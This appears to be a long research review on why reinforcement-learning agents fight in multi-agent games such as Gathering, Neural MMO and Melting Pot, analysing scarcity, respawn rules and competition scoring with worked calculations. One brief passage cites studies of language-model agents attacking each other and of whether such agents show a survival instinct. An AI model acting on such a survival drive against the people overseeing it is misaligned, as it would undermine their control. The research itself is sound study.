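The researchers trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, at different combinations of the two settings. They measured aggressiveness by how often agents fired while both agents were in play. Agents became more aggressive when apples grew back slowly and when a tagged rival stayed out of play for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

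According to the paper's main text, agents were highly aggressive where apples were scarce *or* time-outs were long, but the caption to the results says that aggression emerged in settings that *combine* scarcity with costly conflict. When a tagged rival comes straight back, scarcity should still be enough to make agents fight if the main text is right, but should have little effect if the caption is right.

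### What a tag is worth

A rough calculation with invented numbers favours the combination. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every four steps, and that chasing a rival and hitting it twice takes ten steps, during which the attacker picks nothing. Two agents share the apples equally, and an agent alone takes as many as it can. The last three columns show the attacker's net gain or loss in apples from one tag.

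| Apples appearing per step | Harvest per agent per step | 5-step time-out | 25-step time-out | 100-step time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | −2.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | −1.75 | −0.75 | +3.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.63 | +1.88 | +11.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +4.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.90 |

In the top row, apples appear faster than both agents together can pick them, so tagging a rival gains nothing and wastes ten steps. Leibo and colleagues found the same in the game, where even the agents that cared most about future reward did not learn to tag when apples were very abundant.

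Tagging is never worthwhile with a 5-step time-out, because the rival returns before the attacker has made up the time it spent aiming. Longer time-outs make tagging worthwhile at higher levels of abundance. The limiting case is a game like Territory, in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), where a player that is zapped out never returns.

The gain from tagging a rival is largest when the supply of apples is just enough to keep one agent fully busy. Below that level there is less to win, and with almost no apples a tag is worth almost nothing. But *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's own summary of the work (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), shows aggressiveness rising as apples become scarcer. The tested range may not have been extreme enough to show a decline. Or there may be no decline, because an agent that chases a rival misses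 fewer apples when there are fewer to collect. A Q-learning agent will prefer firing even if the advantage is slight.

Agents may also have fired some of the extra shots because they had nothing else to do. An agent waiting for an apple to grow back loses nothing by firing, so scarcity could raise the firing rate without increasing successful tags. The number of shots and the number of hits can diverge, as in the evolving worlds of Bejjani and colleagues, where agents that could see attacked less often than blind ones, but about 75% of their attacks killed.

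### Greed, fear and skill

The calculation leaves out the rival's own shots. To study the incentives when both agents can fire, Leibo and colleagues played policies from the most peaceful and most aggressive settings against each other in every pairing. Most of the settings that posed a conflict between individual and joint interests were a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither attacks than if both do.

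The researchers identify two motives for aggression, greed and fear. Greed applies when the other agent is peaceful, because an aggressive agent can then take all the apples. Fear applies when the other agent is aggressive. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time. An agent whose rival fires therefore does better by firing too, even if it had no initial motive to take more than half the apples.

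How much agents fire also depends on how well they can learn to do it. Agents with larger neural networks fired more, at every level of scarcity according to DeepMind's summary. The researchers suggest this is because hitting a moving rival is a harder skill than picking apples. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, apparently because it helped them more with dodging than with aiming. Agents in a simulation might therefore show little aggression only because they aim poorly.

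### A shared stock that agents can destroy

In Gathering, the experimenters decide how scarce apples are. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, the agents create scarcity themselves. The chance that an apple grows on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 |
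| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 |
| None | 0 | never |

A patch picked down from five apples to two regrows ten times more slowly. An agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably, but in a group, another agent may take an apple that one leaves to help the patch regrow.

Perolat and colleagues call the three phases of learning naivety (plenty of apples and little tagging), tragedy (overharvesting) and maturity (tagging and recovery). At the worst point of the tragedy, the agents emptied the map of apples about halfway through each episode. In maturity, the apples lasted the whole episode.

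The start of the fighting fits the idea that scarcity leads to violence, but the agents fought most after the stock had recovered. The fighting itself helped keep apples plentiful. When the researchers disabled the beam and trained another group, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. Frequent attacks by trained agents in a world full of apples therefore don't show that scarcity was irrelevant to the fighting.

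More fighting is not always better for the group. Perolat and colleagues compared groups with different mixes of taggers and non-taggers, and the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not tag. But taggers collected more than non-taggers in every mix, so each agent did better by tagging. The only stable outcome was for all agents to tag, which gave the group a smaller harvest than it could have had.

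### Guarding a territory

Tagging can also protect apples by keeping others out of one area. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to patrol a small part of the map and drive the others away. It kept the apple stock healthy there, while the other eleven mostly stripped the rest of the map bare. The tagger collected more apples than they did, despite covering less ground.

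An agent that keeps rivals out can gain by leaving an apple unpicked, because the apple helps nearby apples regrow and the guard can pick those later. If rivals are likely to take the apple, leaving it is a waste. However, this guard had an artificial advantage, since nobody could shoot back.

In another experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the researchers changed the walls instead. Three maps had the same number and arrangement of apples. One divided them among rooms with one entrance each, one gave every room two extra entrances, and one had no walls. Harvests were most unequal where rooms were easiest to guard. The first agent to learn to defend a room could take most of the reward for a long time. Its lead eventually disappeared when the rooms were equally productive, but on a fourth map, where apples grew faster in one room, the other agents never caught up.

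These maps show that layout matters as well as the amount of food. With the same apples in the same places, agents gained more from keeping others out when there was a single doorway. But the comparison measures how unequal the harvests were, so it does not establish that agents with a doorway to guard fired more often.

### More agents for the same food

MAgent's demonstration game, also called Gathering, has many more agents. Zheng and colleagues report that the agents learned to rush to the food first but tried to kill each other when two came close. This suggests that they prioritized eating while food was within reach and fought over it when a competitor arrived. The description is brief, though, and includes no kill counts or comparison between richer and poorer worlds.

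In *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted MAgent into a survival task with 160 pieces of food in the centre of the map. With 230 agents, or 0.70 pieces of food per agent, an average of 227 were alive after 200 steps. With 630 agents, or 0.25 pieces per agent, 490 survived. The share that died rose from 1.3% to 22%. The researchers say that agents in the smaller group did not kill each other, while in the larger group those near the food rushed in to eat and those farther away started killing.

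The agents at the back lost very little useful foraging time by fighting, because the food would probably be gone before they arrived. It is less clear what they gained, since killing one of hundreds of competitors barely increases anyone's share of the food, and these agents were badly placed to collect it anyway.

The scoring is another possible explanation. An agent lost 0.1 points for attacking another alone but earned 1 point for attacking in a group. Eating was worth 5 points, so agents near the food could earn more by eating, while group attacks were the best remaining source of reward for those far away. In the smaller group, the reported average reward of 946 exceeds the 800 points available from all the food, and group attacks are the only other positive reward listed.

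The experiment doesn't isolate scarcity, because the number of agents and the food per agent changed together. If the map stayed the same size, the larger group was also nearly three times as crowded. A run with 630 agents and about 440 pieces of food would have matched the smaller group's ratio. If the killing had stopped in that run, scarcity would be the likely cause.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) also treats the ratio of capacity to population as decisive, but its agents overload a shared resource and do not fight.

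### When a rival's death ends the game

*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) places agents in an environment that limits space as well as supplies. The agents are discs that push themselves around a walled room under simulated physics. They carry a short-range weapon and can pick up items that restore health. A circular safe zone shrinks in stages until it disappears, and any agent outside it takes constant damage.

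Fanti's variants differed in rewards, in what ended an episode, and in whether there were boxes and teams, but not in the supply of healing items. In the mildest version for two agents, each earned 1 point per step alive, and the episode ended when both were dead. These agents did not seek each other out, but they almost always attacked a rival that came within range. In a supposedly more competitive version, dead agents lost a point per step and the episode ended as soon as only one agent was left. These agents, which Fanti calls "pacifist", learned to stop attacking each other, and kills almost vanished.

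The rule that a death ended the episode probably explains the difference, because an agent that killed its rival could earn no more points. In the mildest version, the survivor could keep collecting points and had all the remaining healing items to itself. The rival competed for those items just as much in both versions.

Even a reward of 100 points per kill produced few kills. The risk of dying, which carried a further 100-point penalty, seems to have made fighting unattractive. An attack with a 90% chance of killing the rival and a 10% chance of being killed was worth only 80 points. Fanti argues that agents earned more by surviving for a long time before fighting. That is true of the total score, but these agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so even an endless life at 1 point per step had a discounted value of only 100 points, about the same as a certain kill.

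In versions with two teams of two, agents attacked opponents within range and later spread out across the room, sometimes leaving the safe zone. Fanti suggests they had learned that standing near others was dangerous. An opponent's attack did far more damage than being outside the zone, so avoiding an attack could be worth some loss of health.

The safe zone shrinks until no space is left, but agents did not regularly fight over the last safe spot. Fanti thinks such fights might appear with more training on the final phase. But the winner would survive only a little longer, since the zone soon disappears.

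### More food and more predators

More food can also lead to more killing when some agents eat others. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) describes simulated prey and predators that evolve under different rates of food regrowth. Faster regrowth led to more predators and fewer prey. When food was scarce, more of the prey evolved to prefer being alone, which the researchers attribute to the advantage of foraging separately. Competition for food also seems to have kept agents apart in the Neural MMO experiments without combat. The prey-predator study is about evolution over generations, so it does not show how a single agent would learn to respond to hunger.

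*TerraLingua* (2026) likewise reports the most aggression among language-model agents where food was plentiful, although antagonistic acts were rare overall. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found that the mix of sharing and attacking differed between models.

*Shaping Emergent Competitive and Cooperative Behaviors in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Erickson, 2026), an undergraduate honours project, varied the value of a resource rather than its supply. Teams of agents could mine asteroids or fight. They fought less, and more agents survived to the end of episodes, when asteroids earned more reward and when death carried a larger penalty. Some fighting persisted under both changes, which Erickson attributes to the agents' pursuit of short-term reward.

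In Gathering, making each apple worth 2 points instead of 1 would double both what an agent gains by removing a rival and what it loses by spending time on the chase, so the trade-off would stay the same. In Erickson's game, higher asteroid rewards did reduce fighting, so agents there were probably not fighting just to have more asteroids to themselves. Attacking may have brought some other reward, which the reward for mining could exceed once asteroids were worth more.

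## Respawn, spawn protection and permanent death

Killing a rival reduces competition only for as long as the rival stays out of play. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found that agents fired more when a tagged rival was removed for longer. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment for most other rules about defeat, so their effects on fighting can only be inferred.

Suppose that having one rival fewer is worth $g$ per step to the attacker, and that the rival stays away for $L$ steps. The kill is then worth

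$$K = \ell + g\,\frac{1-\gamma^{L}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\ell$ is the value of the loot. If the rival never returns, the second term reaches its maximum of $g/(1-\gamma)$. The table shows what share of that maximum the attacker gets from shorter absences.

| Steps out of play | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 25 | 22% | 72% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
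| 300 | 95% | almost 100% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent gains almost as much from a rival's 300-step absence as from its permanent removal. With a factor of 0.95, as in Neural MMO v1.3, a 100-step absence is enough. Permanent death makes a larger difference if competition becomes fiercer later in the game, because the gain per step, $g$, then grows while the rival is away.

### Replacement in Neural MMO

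In the 2019 version of Neural MMO, the server removes dead agents and adds one new agent per tick whenever the number alive is below the cap. In a full world, the server therefore replaces a dead agent almost immediately, so a kill barely changes the number of competitors and the main lasting gain is the loot. A species also cannot take over the world by killing the others, because the server picks each new agent's species at random, regardless of how many of that species have died.

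The attacker may still face less competition nearby for a while. Suarez and colleagues have newcomers enter at a random point along the edge of the map, and their example maps are 80 tiles wide. A newcomer needs about 40 ticks to walk to the centre and carries food for only 32, so it has to forage on the way. By the formula above, 40 ticks without a rival bring about a third of the benefit of a rival's permanent absence. An attacker near the edge, however, might get a new neighbour at once. Killing for territory should therefore bring more benefit in the interior, though the researchers do not report testing this.

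Newcomers also bring supplies that other agents can take. At most one agent enters per tick and a melee kill yields ten food, so in the long run kills can provide roughly ten food per tick. That would feed about ten of the world's possible 128 agents without any foraging.

Neural MMO replaces a dead agent with a new one, whereas respawn brings the same agent back. An attacker in Neural MMO risks everything it would have earned in the rest of its life, but killing a rival reduces competition for only a tick or so. The attacker's potential loss and the reduced competition are both temporary with respawn, and both last until the episode ends with permanent death. Leaving loot aside, replacement therefore gives agents the least reason to kill of the three rules.

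### When the dead stay dead

*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the game in which death is permanent. Sixteen teams of eight agents start around the edge of a map 128 tiles wide, and a team is out once its last member dies. From tick 240, a safe zone shrinks by one tile every 16 ticks. Agents outside it take damage that grows with their distance from it.

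If the zone starts as wide as the map and loses one tile on each side at a time, it covers about 14% of its original area by tick 880. A rival killed at tick 100 can't compete for that space.

Permanent death also makes each successive kill more valuable. The number of competitors falls over time, whereas it stays near the cap when dead agents are replaced, and a kill adds much more to each survivor's share of the food when few agents are left. An agent can therefore gain by staying out of early fights and letting its competitors kill each other.

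However, permanent death does not always lead to fighting. Dead agents never return in Fanti's environment either, yet agents almost stopped killing when a death ended the episode. They also had little loot to gain, because a dying agent drops only what it carries and these agents used healing items as soon as they picked them up.

In the Territory games of *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test games, players claim walls by painting them. The paint dries after 25 steps, and each wall then earns its owner an average of 0.01 points per step. A player that is hit twice is permanently removed, and all its walls become unclaimed.

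Suppose an attacker removes a rival that owns 20 walls and immediately repaints them all. Once the paint dries, the walls together earn 0.2 points per step. With 500 steps left, the attacker gains 95 points. If the rival came back after 50 steps and retook its walls, the gain would be 5 points. A discount factor of 0.99 narrows the difference, to 15.4 points against 3.5.

Any neighbour can paint the walls before the attacker does, though. In one version, each player starts in its own room. The designers point out that a player who leaves to invade another room exposes its own, so one invasion can lead to several. This is their analysis of the incentives, not a measured result. Some of the aggressive opponents in their tests also learned to fight while training with players that earned extra reward for zapping, so those opponents are not evidence that permanent removal makes agents aggressive.

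### Fixed delays

Other games in the collection bring players back after a fixed delay. In one family of these games, a player fires a beam to start an exchange whose payoff depends on what the two players have collected. Both then leave the game, for 50 steps in some versions and 5 in others, so the player that fired can't collect resources while the other is away.

In another simulation, players defend rooms full of apples, and an intruder that gets zapped can return and try again. A guard has to win every encounter to keep the room. If zapping removed the intruder permanently, the guard would have to win only once. Respawning reduces the benefit of each successful defence but may increase the number of fights. The same applies in capture-the-flag, where defeated players return to their base.

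In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), a first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. If the target is hit again within 50 steps, it loses 10 points and is removed for 25 steps. The attacker does not receive the lost points, so the penalty gives agents a strong reason to avoid being hit twice but no direct reason to hit anyone.

### Protecting newcomers

Agents in the 2019 Neural MMO are immune to attack for their first 15 ticks. Suarez and colleagues added this rule to prevent "spawn killing", in which players repeatedly attack newcomers as soon as they enter. They note that human online games often have similar protection because spawn killing makes play dull.

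The rule also makes some ambushes a net loss of food and water. An attacker that follows one newcomer for 15 ticks without foraging uses 15 of each and regains only 10 of each from a melee kill. Waiting at a busy part of the edge could still be worthwhile, since some agents there will have just lost their immunity.

The researchers mention no rule against newcomers attacking others while immune. If newcomers can attack, their first 15 ticks are the safest time to fight, because the risk $q$ of dying in an attack is zero and any loot is a gain. Protection could then shift some of the killing from veterans to newcomers. The published experiments do not compare different lengths of immunity, so they do not show whether this happens.

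On its standard map, version 1.3 kept a ban on attacking recent arrivals. For a larger map, Suarez and colleagues designed a system in which the area where agents enter is completely safe but contains little or no food. Beyond it, an agent can be attacked only by others whose combat level is within a fixed distance of its own. The farther an agent travels, the more food it finds and the stronger the agents that may attack it.

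Level limits rule out many of the easiest kills, in which a veteran attacks a beginner at little risk. Agents of similar strength have more equal chances, so fewer fights should be worth starting under the attack condition. The safe area only postpones the danger, because an agent that stays there will starve. These effects are also untested, since the researchers trained their agents on the standard map.

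Protection during training can also leave agents unprepared for a game with less of it. In *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025), co-winner Yao Feng describes starting training with 20 ticks of immunity, then drawing a new value between 0 and 20 at random after each death. Feng argues that long immunity helps agents explore at first, but that an agent that always has it may do badly when the value changes.

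That is plausible, but the competition does not establish it, because Feng also changed the network, the rewards and other training settings, and reported no test that changed only the immunity. The other winning team tied with Feng and listed no change to immunity.

### What death costs the learner

The 2019 Neural MMO gives an agent 1 point for every tick it stays alive. Version 1.3 gives nothing until the agent dies, then −1. This looks like a switch from rewarding life to punishing death, but with the same discount factor the two schemes are equivalent. For an agent that dies after $T$ ticks, the returns are

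$$R_{+} = \frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad R_{-} = -\gamma^{T}, \qquad R_{+} = \frac{1+R_{-}}{1-\gamma}$$

One return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, so both schemes give the same ranking of all gambles between a longer and a shorter life. An agent should therefore accept the same risks in a fight under either scheme. The scale can still matter when the agent must weigh survival against other rewards, and it may affect how quickly a network learns.

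The two reward schemes are equivalent only with discounting. Without it, an agent that is certain to die eventually gets −1 no matter when it dies, so it has no reason to delay death. Under the scheme that gives a point per tick, it would still gain by surviving longer.

Suarez and colleagues also lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, which matters far more. The table shows how heavily an agent weighs a death, depending on how far in the future it is, compared with dying immediately.

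| Ticks until death | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 13% | less than 0.01% |

At 0.95, an agent has little reason to prepare for a famine 50 ticks away or to fight for food it will need only then. In the earlier example of an agent with 50 ticks left and a harmless rival, the highest acceptable risk falls from 13% to about 3%. This is a calculation, and comparing agents from the two versions of the game would not test it because the versions differ in so many other ways.

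The size of a penalty that builds up over time depends on how long the episode continues after a death. In Fanti's "pacifist" versions, the penalty was one point per step after death, but the first death ended the episode, so the penalty had almost no time to accumulate. The two agents' total rewards differed by only 1 point.

In the 2023 competition, Kun Zhang, who entered as "Mori", meant to penalise agents for dying, but a coding error gave them 0.02 points for it instead. Zhang describes the effect as "seemingly beneficial", which may mean that the agents did better or only that the penalty had become a bonus.

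Even if the agents did better, the bonus probably wasn't the cause. Completing a task earned 3 points, 150 times the bonus, and recovering health earned 0.02, the same as the bonus. Dying for the bonus would raise an agent's expected reward only if it would otherwise earn almost nothing in the rest of its life. Zhang reports no run with the error corrected, and says that results depended heavily on the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. When Choe and colleagues retrained the model, it performed slightly worse than the original, which they attribute to the same instability.

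### Credit after death

It makes sense for a lone agent's reward to stop at death, but an agent on a team may die in a way that helps the others win. If its record ends when it dies, it never receives the reward for that win, and training assigns no value to the fatal action.

*On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) calls this the *posthumous credit assignment* problem and demonstrates it in a game called Dungeon Escape. Five agents must get a key from a dragon. An agent can kill the dragon only by running into it, which also removes that agent. A teammate can then take the key to the exit, which earns the whole team 1 point.

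Suppose the team escapes 90% of the time after a sacrifice. The agent that dies records a reward of 0. If it holds back and a teammate makes the sacrifice half the time, it gets 0.45 on average. An agent trained the ordinary way therefore learns to leave the dragon to someone else, and if all five learn this, nobody gets the key.

Agents trained separately with PPO, a standard method, behaved in much the same way. They learned to use the key but not to obtain it. They succeeded about half the time, when one of them bumped into the dragon by accident. Their reward fell during training, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the dragon.

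The usual way to give a dead agent credit for its team's result is to put it in an *absorbing state*. The agent stays in the training record until its team finishes, with a dummy observation and no influence on the game. But the network has to learn that the same dummy observation can come before a win or a loss. It also needs an input for every agent that might be alive, and agents that no longer do anything still take up memory and processing time.

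Cohen and colleagues' method, MA-POCA, does without dummy observations. During training, a central network called a *critic* looks at all the living agents and estimates the team's future reward. It uses *attention*, a technique that can combine information from any number of agents. When one dies, the critic estimates what the survivors will earn, and that estimate counts towards the dead agent's last action. In a simplified one-step form, the credit is

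$$A = r + \gamma V(\text{survivors}) - b$$

where $r$ is the team's immediate reward, $V$ is the critic's estimate, and $b$ is the return the team could expect, given what the others did, averaged over the actions this agent might have taken. If the survivors have a 90% chance of escaping and $b$ is 0.5, then $A$ is about 0.39 at a discount factor of 0.99. Because this is positive, training makes the sacrifice more likely. The critic is only for training, and in play each agent still acts on its own observations.

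MA-POCA and COMA, a similar method with absorbing states, both eventually found the best strategy in Dungeon Escape, so both solve the credit problem, but MA-POCA learned considerably faster. Attention probably accounts for part of the difference in speed, since MA-POCA was also slightly faster in two games where no agents died.

Another option is to end the agent's record at death and add the team's later rewards, discounted, to its last step. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) calls this correct in theory but warns that it can harm learning. The paper prefers *death masking*, which replaces the dead agent's information with zeros and an identity number. This clearly helped in the paper's experiments, but the researchers have no full theoretical explanation for why.

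Credit after death matters for combat because it changes how much risk an agent should take. Let $W$ be the value of what the team earns after the agent dies. Against a harmless rival, attacking pays when

$$q < \frac{V_{\text{loot}} - V_{\text{no loot}}}{V_{\text{loot}} - W}$$

In the example with 50 ticks left, the limit is 13% if $W$ is zero and 23% if $W$ is 20. Without credit for what happens later, team fighters would probably learn to be too cautious. Dungeon Escape supports the general point, but its agents sacrifice themselves to a scripted dragon and do not fight other learners.

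Some team rewards have the opposite problem and penalize death too little. In Fanti's two-against-two games, a team kept receiving reward while either member was alive, and one member often died early outside the safe zone. The 2021 version of Neural MMO came with sample code for a reward that combines an agent's own death with deaths on its team. In a team of eight, with the two parts weighted equally, Suarez and colleagues' formula deducts about 0.56 points for an agent's own death and 0.06 for a teammate's.

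Permanent death also affects how much practice each agent gets. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) describes a world that continues until every agent has died. Agents that survive longer collect more experience, which could improve them further and widen their lead over the others. The researchers did not see this happen in 100 million steps of training.

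In the 2023 Neural MMO competition, so many agents died early that empty entries often made up 90% of the training data from the last quarter of a game. Choe and colleagues found that these entries made learning unstable, and modified their software to leave them out. Their baseline also stopped games once fewer than eight agents were left, to gather experience faster. One of the winning teams turned off this early stopping because agents were missing the rewards for difficult tasks late in the game. Agents also get the least practice in fights between the last few survivors, where a kill removes the largest share of the remaining competition.

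## How scoring rules shaped fighting in the Neural MMO competitions

Four public competitions used Neural MMO between 2021 and 2023. The organisers set the scoring rules, and entrants could train or hand-write any policy they thought would score well. Each match was a free-for-all among many separate players or teams, usually with 128 agents on the map. The value of a kill changed from one contest to the next.

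| Competition | Version of the game | Who competed | What a kill earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.5 | Single agents, then teams of 8 or 32 | Progress towards combat tasks worth at most 25 of 100 points |
| IJCAI 2022 | 1.5, adapted | 16 teams of 8 | 4, 10 or 21 of 84 points for 1, 3 or 6 kills |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 1.6 | 16 teams of 8 | 0.5 points each, with no limit |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 2.0 | Individual agents | Nothing, unless the agent's own task called for it |

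(IJCAI and NeurIPS are the research conferences that hosted the last three.)

The game and the entrants changed along with the scoring rules across the four competitions, so differences in fighting cannot be attributed to the rules alone. There also seem to be no published kill rates for comparing all four. The competitions are better evidence about which strategies can win under a given rule than about how much fighting the rule causes.

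### The 2021 pilot

The first contest had three rounds. According to AIcrowd, which hosted it, entrants controlled one agent among 128 in the first round and a team of 8 in the second. In the third, they controlled a team of 32 on a map 64 times larger, with 1,024 agents. Entrants scored by completing foraging, combat and exploration tasks at three levels of difficulty, worth 4, 10 and 25 points. Only the hardest task completed in each category counted.

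In *The Neural-MMO Benchmark*, a later-dated copy of the proposal for this contest, Suarez, Mohanty and colleagues (2023) say they set the thresholds by testing ready-made policies. They adjusted the tasks until these policies completed the easy ones about half the time, the normal ones 10% of the time and the hard ones less than 1% of the time. They evidently aimed to make combat tasks about as hard as the others, not to produce a particular amount of fighting.

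The proposal also banned policies hard-coded to single out one entrant's agents for attack ("harassment") or to spare one entrant's agents ("teaming"). *The Third Neural MMO Challenge* (Suarez, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the proposal for NeurIPS 2022, repeats the ban. The rule allowed entrants to write a policy that avoided everybody, but not one that kept a truce with a chosen partner. This rules out anything like the enforceable agreements on which restraint depended in Bossert and colleagues' truels.

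Suarez recalls in a 2024 doctoral thesis that over 200 people signed up but submitted only a handful of capable entries. That is too few to learn much about which strategies the scoring favoured.

### IJCAI 2022: no points after the sixth kill

The second contest drew 1,679 submissions. Teams played for 1,024 ticks, and the team with the most points won. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* lists four tasks, again with points only for the highest level reached:

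| Task | 4 points | 10 points | 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance explored | 32 | 64 | 127 |
| Foraging skill | Level 20 | Level 35 | Level 50 |
| Equipment | Level 1 | Level 10 | Level 20 |
| Players defeated | 1 | 3 | 6 |

An agent earned 4 points for its first kill, another 6 for its third and another 11 for its sixth. No other kill added points by itself. An agent with five kills therefore had a strong reason to seek a sixth, but almost no reason to keep killing after that.

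The official rules, in AIcrowd's *IJCAI 2022 The Neural MMO Challenge* (2022), give a team the points for a task if any one of its agents completes it. Read literally, this rule required one agent to make all six kills for the six-kill task. Two teammates with three kills each would earn their team 10 points, and six teammates with one kill each would earn only 4. So the rule favoured a team with one specialist killer and seven agents that stayed out of fights.

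Such a specialist can also afford a lot of risk. Let $p$ be the chance that an attack kills the target, $q$ the chance that the attacker dies, and $D$ the number of points its team can expect to lose if it does. For an agent with five kills, attacking pays when

$$11p > qD$$

If teammates handle the other three tasks, then when the specialist dies the team loses little more than the chance to wait for an easier victim. $D$ is small, and most attacks are worth trying. If the specialist is also the team's best explorer and $D$ is 20, an attack with a 50% chance of success is worth up to a 27.5% risk of death.

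Kills after the sixth could still be somewhat useful. A dead opponent can't complete any more tasks for its own team, although this helps fourteen other teams as much as the killer's. AIcrowd also offered a certificate and a reward to the entrant with the most kills, and a similar award for exploration.

A team could earn 63 of the 84 points without killing anyone. The organisers compared four entrants with average totals close to 68.79. One of them, zhangzhang, scored highly for defeating players but had poor equipment, and the organisers infer that it mainly relied on killing other players' agents. Another, kongkong, reached a similar total by doing better in foraging and equipment.

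However, none of the four can have been entirely peaceful. A total of 68.79 is 5.79 more than full marks in the other three tasks would give, and a team that killed exactly one player in every match would earn only 4 points for it. Even the foragers must therefore have had an agent with at least three kills in some matches.

### Stronger opponents at IJCAI

Entrants could also test their policies against opponents supplied by the organisers, in three stages. The first stage used three hand-written scripts. "Combat" attacked nearby agents, "Forage" gathered resources and tried to flee from fights, and "Random" wandered. The second stage used trained agents that each acted on their own observations. In the third, one network controlled all eight members of a team. It trained against fifteen other teams that it also controlled, with the contest's score as its reward. It did better than the second-stage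 agents on all four tasks, including killing.

The results for one entry show how the same policy did against different opponents. AIcrowd's *Submission #181200*, by a team called "here", gives the following averages:

| | First-stage opponents | Second-stage opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Players defeated | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Time alive (ticks) | 954 | 465 |
| Distance explored | 121 | 75 |
| Players defeated per 1,000 ticks alive | 6.2 | 4.5 |

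The last row is the first divided by the second. Defeats fell by 64%, but defeats per tick alive fell by only 27%, so most of the drop seems to have come from dying sooner. The defeats alone are therefore not enough to conclude that this policy became much more cautious when it met better fighters. The calculation assumes that both figures describe the same agents, but AIcrowd's listing does not define either figure. The defeats might be those of the team's best killer, while the time alive is an average for the whole team.

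The organisers report something similar for the winning team, passerby, which explored much more of the map against weaker opponents than against stronger ones. They present this as a change of strategy. Its agents may have been avoiding stronger opponents, or they may have covered less ground because they died earlier.

### NeurIPS 2022: half a point per kill

For the third contest, Suarez and colleagues planned to award points for tasks again, probably for obtaining items and reaching milestones in professions such as fishing or alchemy. The final rules, which Liu and colleagues describe, instead rewarded killing and outlasting other teams. A team earned 0.5 points for each final blow it landed on an opponent, with no limit. The team that survived longest earned another 10 points, second place earned 6, third place earned 5, and so on.

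The difference between first and second place for survival was thus 4 points, or eight kills, which is one entire opposing team. The difference between second and third was only two kills. Suppose a fight brings a team $k$ kills on average, but lowers its chance of finishing first instead of second by $d$. The fight is worthwhile when

$$0.5k > 4d, \quad \text{or} \quad d < \frac{k}{8}$$

For one expected kill, a team should give up at most 12.5 percentage points of its chance of first place. If it is competing for second rather than third, it can give up as many as 50 percentage points of its chance of second. A team with no hope of first place therefore has less to lose from a fight, and much more reason to attack, than a team that expects to outlast everyone.

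Kills could also earn a team far more points in total than survival. A team that killed all 120 opponents would earn 60 points, six times the reward for surviving longest, and would earn that reward too because no opponents would be left. Death was permanent in this contest, so wiping out a team left one fewer rival for the survival points. Trying to kill opponents made a team less likely to survive only if it might lose the fight.

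In matches between entrants, Liu and colleagues ranked teams with TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates skill from the order in which teams finish, so winning by 50 points was no better than winning by half a point. A team that outlasted everyone without a kill would score 10 and lose to a team that came second in survival but made nine kills, which would score 10.5. A tenth kill would not change the result between them. So in practice the benefit of kills was limited here too, by how well the other teams were doing. IJCAI used TrueSkill only to choose the last sixteen teams and then ranked those by average points, so the size of a win did count in its final stage.

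The final-blow rule also meant that some kills took less effort than others. Agents in this version started with 100 health, according to Suarez and colleagues. An agent that took off 90 of an opponent's health would earn nothing if a third agent landed the last hit. Joining another agent's fight late could therefore be more rewarding than starting one.

### Why the aggressive team won

Most entrants played cautiously even though there was no limit on kill points. Liu and colleagues explain that these teams avoided fights to protect their survival points, which allowed an aggressive team, realikun, to grow stronger. Realikun won every track of the contest.

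The game's rules make this plausible, because agents still raised their combat skills by fighting, and in version 1.6 a higher skill also let them use better weapons and armour. A team that won its early fights would have an advantage in later ones, while a team that hid would gain no combat experience. Caution may have made sense for each team at the start of a match but left all of them weaker than realikun by the end.

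If this is right, aggression worked partly because it was rare. An aggressive team among fifteen cautious ones can choose its victims. If several teams were aggressive, they would often meet each other, and a team likely to lose such a fight would do better to hide. One could test this by entering a cautious team in a match filled with copies of realikun and checking whether it finishes ahead of them.

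However, the organisers' explanation doesn't quite account for realikun winning every track. Entries also played against built-in opponents, and other entrants' caution can't have helped realikun there. Realikun may have been the best policy overall, and so able to take fights that would have been too risky for others. Good fighters have more to gain from attacking, so a correlation between aggression and success doesn't show how much a weaker team would have gained by attacking more.

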